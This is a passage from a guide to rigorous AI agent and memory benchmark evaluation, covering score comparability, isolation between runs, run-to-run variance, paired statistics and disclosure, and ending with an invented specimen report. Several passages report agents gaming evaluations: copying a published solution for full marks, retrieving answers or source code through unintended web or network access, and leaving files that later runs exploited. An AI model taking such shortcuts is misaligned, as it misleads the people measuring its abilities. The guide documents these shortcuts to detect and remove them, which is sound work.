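| Agent Zero Memory | 95.60% | Not given | Does not name the version of the test or the judge |

Chronos answered 12 more questions correctly than OMEGA, although their reported scores are almost the same, at 95.6% and 95.4%. OMEGA reports an average that gives each question type the same weight, however many questions it contains. With six types, a correct answer to one of the 30 preference questions adds 0.56 percentage points to this average, compared with 0.2 in a plain count, so averaging helps a system that does well on the small categories.

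The highest score, from agentmemory V4, comes from an easier test. Its input averaged 1.9 sessions per question instead of the usual 40 to 60, so the system hardly had to search. Archivist used a newer Claude model and changed some of the judge's instructions, so its score of 479 does not show that it beats Chronos, and Chanhnourack does not claim the lead.

Anyone who publishes a score can prevent most of this confusion by also publishing the number of correct answers, the exact input file, the names and versions of the reader and judge, and the judge's instructions. Publishing each answer with its mark also lets others re-mark the answers with their own judge. Chanhnourack found no system tested on the full histories whose developers had published marks for individual questions.

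### Looking for ways to score without the ability

A benchmark can have a correct answer key and a careful judge and still pass agents that lack the ability it is meant to test. One simple check is to run a program without that ability. For example, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software for deployment, used a program that only copied values from the task descriptions. The program solved the pilot tasks because the descriptions contained 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks required. The developers discarded those scores, removed the values from the descriptions and made the copying program a permanent check. An agent with no memory store serves the same purpose in a memory test. In the second study of *DreamBench-SWE*, such an agent passed 21 of 180 tests, while agents with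 memory passed between 82 and 97.

Reading the logs can reveal shortcuts that a simple program would not find. Of the 1,000 answers in the two high-effort Grok runs, 28 came from sessions in which the model looked for information outside the prompt. In most of these sessions it searched only the tool's own records, but one web search returned a public discussion that quoted the expected answer. Leaving out those 28 answers did not change the finding that this setup did worse.

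#### Shortcuts in AutoLab

AutoLab is a set of 36 long research and engineering tasks. According to *AutoLab* (2026), at least two experts other than the contributor reviewed each task, and one of their four criteria was that an agent could not pass by manipulating the scoring. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still found a shortcut in 24 of the 36 tasks.

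| Source of the shortcut | Tasks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring process, for example timed trials that reuse the same input | 11 | Use new, secret inputs for each trial, clear stored results and check the whole output |
| Hidden test data or settings that the agent can read | 8 | Keep them in a separate environment that only the scorer can reach |
| A published solution | 4 | Use a new problem with no public answer |
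| A predictable pattern in the task's data | 1 | Hide or vary the pattern |
| None found | 12 | |

The paper's abstract describes these results as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks. The detailed results support only the narrower claim that a shortcut was available in those tasks. On one task that was meant to require a search, the agent reproduced a published solution and received full marks. On another, it could have read the expected results but wrote a real program instead. Such shortcuts are still worth removing because another agent may use them.

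The count of 24 is uncertain because Shao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, to judge the evidence. On 53 transcripts from another benchmark that people had also labelled, GPT-5.5 found 29 of the 38 cases in which the agent had copied a source, and wrongly flagged two others. If it did about as well on AutoLab, some of the 12 apparently clean tasks may have shortcuts too.

Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut matters by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. In the five cases from other benchmarks where they could make this comparison, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference came from a summarising task in which the agent read the chapter and then stopped, with no attempt to cheat. The harness gave full marks to the empty file, even though its own validity check had marked the submission invalid.

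They recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scorer change. A stronger agent may find a route that earlier ones missed, so an audit done with older models is weak evidence about newer models' scores.

### Verifying isolation between runs

Suppose a shop's payment service confirms a refund request at once but updates the order in the database a few seconds later. If the harness checks the database before that update, it marks a successful refund as a failure. If the next run uses the same database, the late update may change an order that the second agent is working on.

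Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, reproduced both errors by replaying fixed tool calls with delays of up to a quarter of a second. When two runs shared a service, the first changed the second in all 150 pairs with a delay and in none of the 50 without one. This never happened when each run had its own copy of the data or when there was a verified reset between runs. Immediate scoring also marked all 150 delayed changes as failures, although every one later succeeded. The experiment shows how these errors arise, but because Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays, it does not estimate how often they occur in real benchmarks.

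The UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in a cybersecurity test left behind instructions and files, which agents in later runs found and used.

Leftovers of this kind make pass^k misleading, because it assumes independent runs. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time from a fresh start. Three independent runs all succeed with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. If the first run leaves something behind that makes the next two end the same way, all three succeed with probability 0.5. pass^3 is then four times too high, and the error doesn't show in the average success rate, which is 50% in both cases.

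Declaring a test environment isolated does not prove that it is. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into tasks for agents, had declared that agents had no network access, but later found that 19 setup scripts had changed the setting to public. In 5,314 runs, agents issued 455 commands directed at the original source of the software. At least 21 of these commands retrieved something, and 13 of the runs with retrievals counted as solved. *ScienceIDE* now checks the running environment itself and discards any run with a confirmed retrieval.

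A reset needs a similar check. The harness should wait until every pending operation has finished or been cancelled, restore the starting state, and then read that state back to confirm it. If it resets too early, an unfinished operation can still change the restored state.

Resetting the environment is harder in memory tests, because the memory store has to persist between sessions but be cleared between episodes. An evaluator can test both by having the agent save a random string in the first session. The string should still be there in the second session and gone when a new episode starts. If the agents in a team have private stores, no other agent should be able to find the string.

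Published benchmark descriptions seldom let a reader confirm that runs are separate. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed ten benchmarks and found that eight clearly describe how they reset or keep data, but only three, including τ-bench and SWE-bench, give clear evidence that runs are separate. Six do not explain what happens to unfinished operations. One person classified the benchmarks, and private versions may have better safeguards. If an evaluator cannot separate the runs, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the connection between them or counting connected runs as a single result. In their replay, counting them this way reduced 400 runs to 200 results.

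## Repeating runs, judging differences and reporting the result

An agent rarely gets the same score twice, even with a correct answer key, a consistent judge and isolated runs. A researcher has to know how much the score varies across runs of the same setup before crediting a new team or memory design with a gain of a few points.

### Why the same setup gives different scores

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature 0 a model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should get the same reply. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens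 and eight as New York City.

Rounding can make a model give different replies to the same prompt. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies with software that keeps the order fixed. That software took 42 seconds on a speed test that normally takes 26, and people who use a model through a company's API can't install it.

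Small differences between runs can grow as an agent acts on them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In two runs of one task at temperature 0, the agent's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the issue. Across all 500 tasks, the scores of the best and worst runs of the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart.

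Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation, and in one harness it cut the success rate of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behaviour under test.

The computing resources available during a test also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same Claude model in the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited resources than with strict limits. Under strict limits, some agents run out of memory because they begin by installing large software packages. Anthropic recommends publishing the limits, running tests on several days, and treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the setups match.

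Repeating a memory test should mean rebuilding the memory store as well as asking the questions again. *SubtleMemory* (2026) did this for six memory systems, and no score moved by more than 1.59 points. *MemCode* (2026) ran its system on LoCoMo six times at temperature 0 and got between 1,199 and 1,212 of the 1,540 questions right. It reports a run with 1,203 right, slightly below its average, rather than its best run. Scores on small samples vary much more. *MEME* (2026) ran five repeats on ten episodes, and one system's accuracy on one type of task had a standard deviation of 15 points.

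If an agent carries lessons from one task to the next, a researcher has to repeat the whole sequence of tasks, starting each run with an empty memory store. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore measures variation between complete runs separately from variation between attempts at a single task.

### Comparing systems on the same tasks

Two agents tested on different tasks may get different scores because one had easier tasks. Giving both agents the same tasks removes most of this problem. The researcher subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and then averages the differences, which is called a paired comparison. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference on a task is

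Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the two agents tend to do poorly on the same tasks. A stronger tendency makes the comparison more precise without requiring extra runs.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates how large a difference between two models must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If each model solves about half of them, the threshold is about 11 points without pairing and about 8 points with pairing, which means comparing the models question by question. Averaging many answers to each question as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

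When each task ends in a pass or a fail, only three numbers matter: the tasks that only A passes (wins), those that only B passes (losses), and the ties. With w wins and l losses in n tasks, the gap is g = (w − l)/n, and its 95% margin is about

1.96 × √[((w + l)/n − g²)/n].

### How far apart equivalent setups can score

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they can see where others failed. It used 100 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the agent and the simulated customer, at temperature 0. Each task had two trials. After a failed trial, the software saved the last three tool calls to a store that the agent in the next trial could use.

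The experiment had three setups. In the "summary" setup, the second agent's prompt began with a summary of the failed calls. In the "warnings" setup, the software added a warning whenever the agent repeated a stored call with the same arguments. In the "no sharing" setup, the store was not used. In each setup, 54% of second trials succeeded, so sharing had no detectable benefit.

In the first trials, 62% of runs succeeded with summary, 54% with no sharing and 44% with warnings, although the store is empty at that point and the three setups should perform equally well. A check on ten tasks confirmed that the first requests were identical byte for byte across the setups. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then ran the same 100 tasks again.

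| First trials compared | First run: wins / losses / ties | Gap | Second run: wins / losses / ties | Gap | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing minus warnings | 21 / 11 / 68 | +10 | 13 / 13 / 74 | 0 | +5 |
| Summary minus no sharing | 18 / 10 / 72 | +8 | 15 / 18 / 67 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Summary minus warnings | 27 / 9 / 64 | +18 | 18 / 21 / 61 | −3 | +7.5 |

The 18-point gap was statistically significant even after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.012), so a researcher who stopped there could have published it as a real effect. In the repeat, the gap was −3 points, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy withdrew their explanation for it. The summary setup also runs some extra code when the store is empty, so they treat only the no-sharing and warnings setups as strictly equivalent. The gap between those two went from +10 points to 0 in the repeat.

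The margin formula would have shown that the +10 could be due to chance. With 21 wins, 11 losses and 68 ties, the margin is 1.96 × √[(0.32 − 0.01)/100] = 0.109, or about 11 points, so the interval runs from −1 to +21 and includes zero. Without pairing, the margin would have been about 14 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy use another method and report an interval of −2 to +16, which also includes zero.

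#### Published gains and the noise floor

The noise floor is the score difference between equivalent setups. For the strictly equivalent pair, the interval over both runs is −2 to +12 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compare this interval with ten published gains from coordination, taken from eight papers. Seven of the gains are below 12 points, one is between 12 and 15, and two are above 15. One of the seven is a 6-point difference between communication methods in SILO-BENCH.

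They stress that the floor does not transfer to other settings, so this comparison can't show that any of the seven gains is false. The ten results come from other models, tasks and measures, and one is not a success rate. In smaller tests with 30 tasks, the gaps between first trials were about 0 points on τ²-bench's airline tasks, and 3.3 to 20 points in the shop with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The floor also depends on the number of tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's 12 points come from 200 pairs of trials, and the two outcomes differed in 29% of them. With 1,000 pairs and the same share of differing outcomes, the margin would be about 3 points, so a published gain of 6 points could be well above the floor of a larger study. The comparison is best read as a reason for each study to measure its own floor, by running one setup twice under two names and analysing the results as if they came from different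 systems.

Some studies already contain such a test. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which evaluates web-development agents, a simulated user gives feedback only after a first attempt fails. First attempts should therefore have the same results with and without this user, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail at temperature 0.

#### Scoring only the runs in which the mechanism could act

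A shared store cannot help while it is empty, so trials with an empty store only add noise to the comparison. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose a separate score for trials in which the store was not empty. Here, those are the second trials of tasks that both setups failed the first time.

| Compared with no sharing | Tasks | Success with sharing | Success without | Tasks with different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
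| Summary | 28 | 14% | 29% | 8 |
| Warnings | 35 | 20% | 34% | 17 |

Sharing did worse in both rows, but neither difference is significant because there were so few disagreements. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy rightly describe this as no detectable effect rather than evidence that sharing does nothing.

Scoring only the tasks where the store has something in it can save a lot of runs. Suppose these active tasks make up 40% of the total, and sharing raises success on them by 10 points. The gain over all tasks is then only 4 points. If outcomes with and without sharing differ on a third of tasks, whether all tasks or only active ones are scored, a researcher would need about 1,600 tasks to detect the 4-point gain reliably. Detecting the 10-point gain would take only about 260 active tasks, or about 650 tasks in total. A company deciding whether to install the store still needs the 4-point figure,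 because it will pay for the store on every task.

The condition for counting a run must not depend on how well the mechanism works. If a memory test counted only the runs in which the agent found the right fact, it would leave out most of the memory's failures. Evaluators can avoid this by labeling which tasks need a stored fact before the runs and selecting tasks by those labels.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

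The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For a paired comparison in which a share D of tasks has different outcomes, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D/δ².

With D = 0.32, as in the first run above, detecting a 5-point gain requires 7.84 × 0.32/0.05² ≈ 1,004 tasks. The slightly more exact formula used by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy gives 1,003 tasks for a 5-point gain, 249 for a 10-point gain and 110 for a 15-point gain. The public shop set of τ²-bench has 114 tasks, so one pass through it can reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more.

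Running those 114 tasks nine times would produce 1,026 pairs, but not 1,026 independent tasks. Repeats can show which agent is better on these 114 tasks, but not whether the same agent would lead on 114 others. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement 36, but these estimates also cover only variation between runs of the same 500 tasks.

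Published error bars often omit the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, for example, calculates its intervals from repeated runs of 89 fixed tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed 17 models under six harnesses. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, but Messing's intervals, which allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, separated none.

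### Dividing the budget among tasks, wordings and repeats

A researcher who can afford 600 runs per agent can spend them on more tasks, more wordings or more repeats. Messing gives a formula for comparing such plans. Simplified to one model setting and no judge, the variance of the average is

T/N + W/V + I/(N × V) + E/(N × V × R),

for N tasks, V wordings and R repeats of each task under each wording. T measures how much results vary between tasks, W between wordings and E between repeats. I measures how much the effect of a wording differs from task to task.

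Suppose that T = 0.10, W = 0.0009, I = 0.04 and E = 0.18 for the difference between two agents. A typical change of wording then moves the difference by √W, or 3 points. With 100 tasks, one wording and six repeats, the variance of the difference is 0.0010 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 + 0.0003 = 0.0026, and the 95% margin is 1.96 × √0.0026, or 10 points.

| Tasks | Wordings | Repeats | Part due to wording, W/V | Total variance | 95% margin |
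|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 0.00090 | 0.00260 | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 0.00015 | 0.00152 | 7.6 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 0.00090 | 0.00143 | 7.4 |
| 300 | 2 | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.00115 | 6.6 |

W is divided only by the number of wordings, so with a single wording, even unlimited tasks and repeats would leave a margin of 1.96 × √0.0009, or 5.9 points. This applies if the wordings are a sample from all the ways someone might phrase the prompt. If the researcher claims only that one agent is better under the wordings tested, the W term drops out.

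The best way to divide the budget depends on the benchmark, so Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, tasks accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for 2.7%. Asking each MMLU question three times left errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as dividing the budget according to the pilot. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter, which caused many answers to be cut off. Including it would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%, so one faulty variant in a pilot can misdirect most of the budget.

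Wang finds repeats more useful than Messing does. In comparisons of two models, answers to the same question usually varied more than results varied between questions. The two findings are compatible because Messing was estimating the accuracy of individual models, where the difficulty of the questions matters a great deal. A paired comparison cancels much of that difficulty and leaves the randomness of the answers, so repeats help more when comparing similar agents than when measuring one. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

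Results for several wordings of one task are not independent, so a confidence interval that counts each one separately will be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates sample sizes and confidence intervals for grouped results and corrects for multiple comparisons.

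### What benchmark papers disclose

Other researchers can check these choices only if a report states them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two published SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model that differed by about ten points. The scores came from different harnesses, and an afternoon of reading did not settle which one to cite.

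One audit covered the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question-and-answer or programming tests. On each of five fields, a paper received 0 if it and its code repository left the information out, 0.5 if they gave part of it, and 1 if they disclosed it in full.

| Field | Examples | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, subset, version of the scoring program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
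| Harness | Prompts, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, temperature, number of runs, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the agents or identified its software environment by a digest, a code that changes whenever the contents change. Several gave a name such as "latest", which can later point to different software. AgentBench scored highest of the eight (0.70), partly because it counts failures by type, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest (0.20).

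Leaving out the harness field would lower the agent papers' average to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers it. The gap therefore comes from the other fields, mainly cost and the description of the benchmark. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and had only the abstract and repository for two of the papers. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, and later papers that use these benchmarks may disclose more.

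### A specimen report

Everything in the following report is invented, including the models and results. It describes a test of a team with persistent memory on the shop tasks from the earlier examples.

Do two agents with a shared memory store complete more tasks than one agent with the same kind of store and the same token budget?

**Answer.** The test did not establish a difference. The team led by 3.0 points on average, but trailed under one of three wordings.

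| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team with shared store | 72% | 70% | 65% | 69% | 1,035 of 1,500 |
| One agent with own store | 66% | 65% | 67% | 66% | 990 of 1,500 |
| Difference | +6 | +5 | −2 | +3 | |

Resampling whole tasks gives a 95% interval of −1.3 to +7.3 points for these three wordings. For untested wordings, an interval based on the three differences is wider, from −7.8 to +13.8 points, and it doesn't yet account for the choice of tasks.

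| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Versions | Agents and simulated customer: Model M, version of October 14, 2026, temperature 1. Judge: Model J, version of September 30. Shop tasks 1.2, harness 3.1, container digest published with the code |
| Dates and hardware | November 3 to 9, 2026, with all setups mixed at all times of day. Each container had 4 GB of memory guaranteed and a limit of 12 GB |
| Tasks | 250, each with two sessions. The harness clears the context after session 1 and keeps the store. It empties the store after every episode |
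| Passing | The final database matches the key, and the judge confirms that the customer heard the right amount and destination |
| Repeats | Two per task and wording, so 250 × 3 × 2 = 1,500 episodes per system. No run discarded; technical errors count as failures |
| Budget | At most 60,000 tokens per episode for the whole team or the single agent, counting everything read and written. Average use: team 41,200, single agent 28,700. Cost at $2 per million tokens: $123.60 and $86.10 |
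| Other baselines, wording 1, one repeat | Team with the store emptied after session 1: 10 of 250 (4.0%). One agent with the full transcript of session 1: 183 of 250 (73.2%) |
| Noise floor | The team against an identical copy, wording 1: 34 wins, 29 losses, 187 ties; +2.0 points, interval −4.2 to +8.2 |
| Tasks that need sharing | In 150 tasks, labelled in advance, the agent that must act was not the one that heard the fact. Team 67.0%, single agent 65.0% |
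| Answer key | Two people solved 50 random tasks and found no errors, so up to about 6% of the key could still be wrong |
| Judge checks | Accepted 98 of 100 right answers and 3 of 100 wrong ones, including vague and outdated answers. Marking 500 answers again changed 6 marks. A second developer's judge disagreed on 19, which two people then decided |
| Team failures | Fact never stored 121, stored but not searched for 158, found but not used 74, agents' actions conflicted 68, technical error 12, other 32; total 465 |
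| Traces | Every model call, tool call and message with its delivery time; the store after each session; final databases; every mark |

The prompts are short enough to print in full. Two readers who had not seen wording 1 agreed that the other wordings express the same request.

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Shop policy, all agents | "An order allows one return or one exchange. Confirm with the customer before changing an order." |
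| Returns agent, wording 1 | "You handle returns; your colleague handles exchanges. Check the notes before you act." |
| Returns agent, wording 2 | "Returns are your job and exchanges are your colleague's. Before acting, check the notes." |
| Returns agent, wording 3 | "Check the notes before you act. You deal with returns, and your colleague deals with exchanges." |
| Exchanges agent | The same three texts with "returns" and "exchanges" swapped |
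| Single agent, wordings 1 to 3 | "You handle returns and exchanges. Check the notes before you act." / "Returns and exchanges are your job. Before acting, check the notes." / "Check the notes before you act. You deal with returns and exchanges." |
| Tool descriptions | "Show an order." "Refund an item to a stated destination." "Exchange an item." "Search the notes." "Add a note." For the team only: "Send your colleague a message." |
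| Memory template | "Notes from earlier sessions, newest first," followed by each note's date, author and text |
| Simulated customer | "Act as the customer described. Give details only when asked. Never repeat in session 2 what you said in session 1." |
| Task text, one of 250 | Session 1: "Ask about delivery times. Mention that you want all refunds on a gift card." Session 2: "Return the lamp." |
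| Judge | "Does the reply give the amount and destination in the key? Answer yes or no." |

Publishing the traces lets others test a different reader on the same memories. For example, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a benchmark of long-running memory, saves every model call so that anyone can replay a run exactly. It also archives the memory store at every checkpoint.

The invented team could easily have appeared better if its developers had tested only wording 1 and treated the 500 pairs of runs as independent. If 28% of the pairs had different outcomes, they would have reported a lead of 6 points with an interval of about +1.4 to +10.6.
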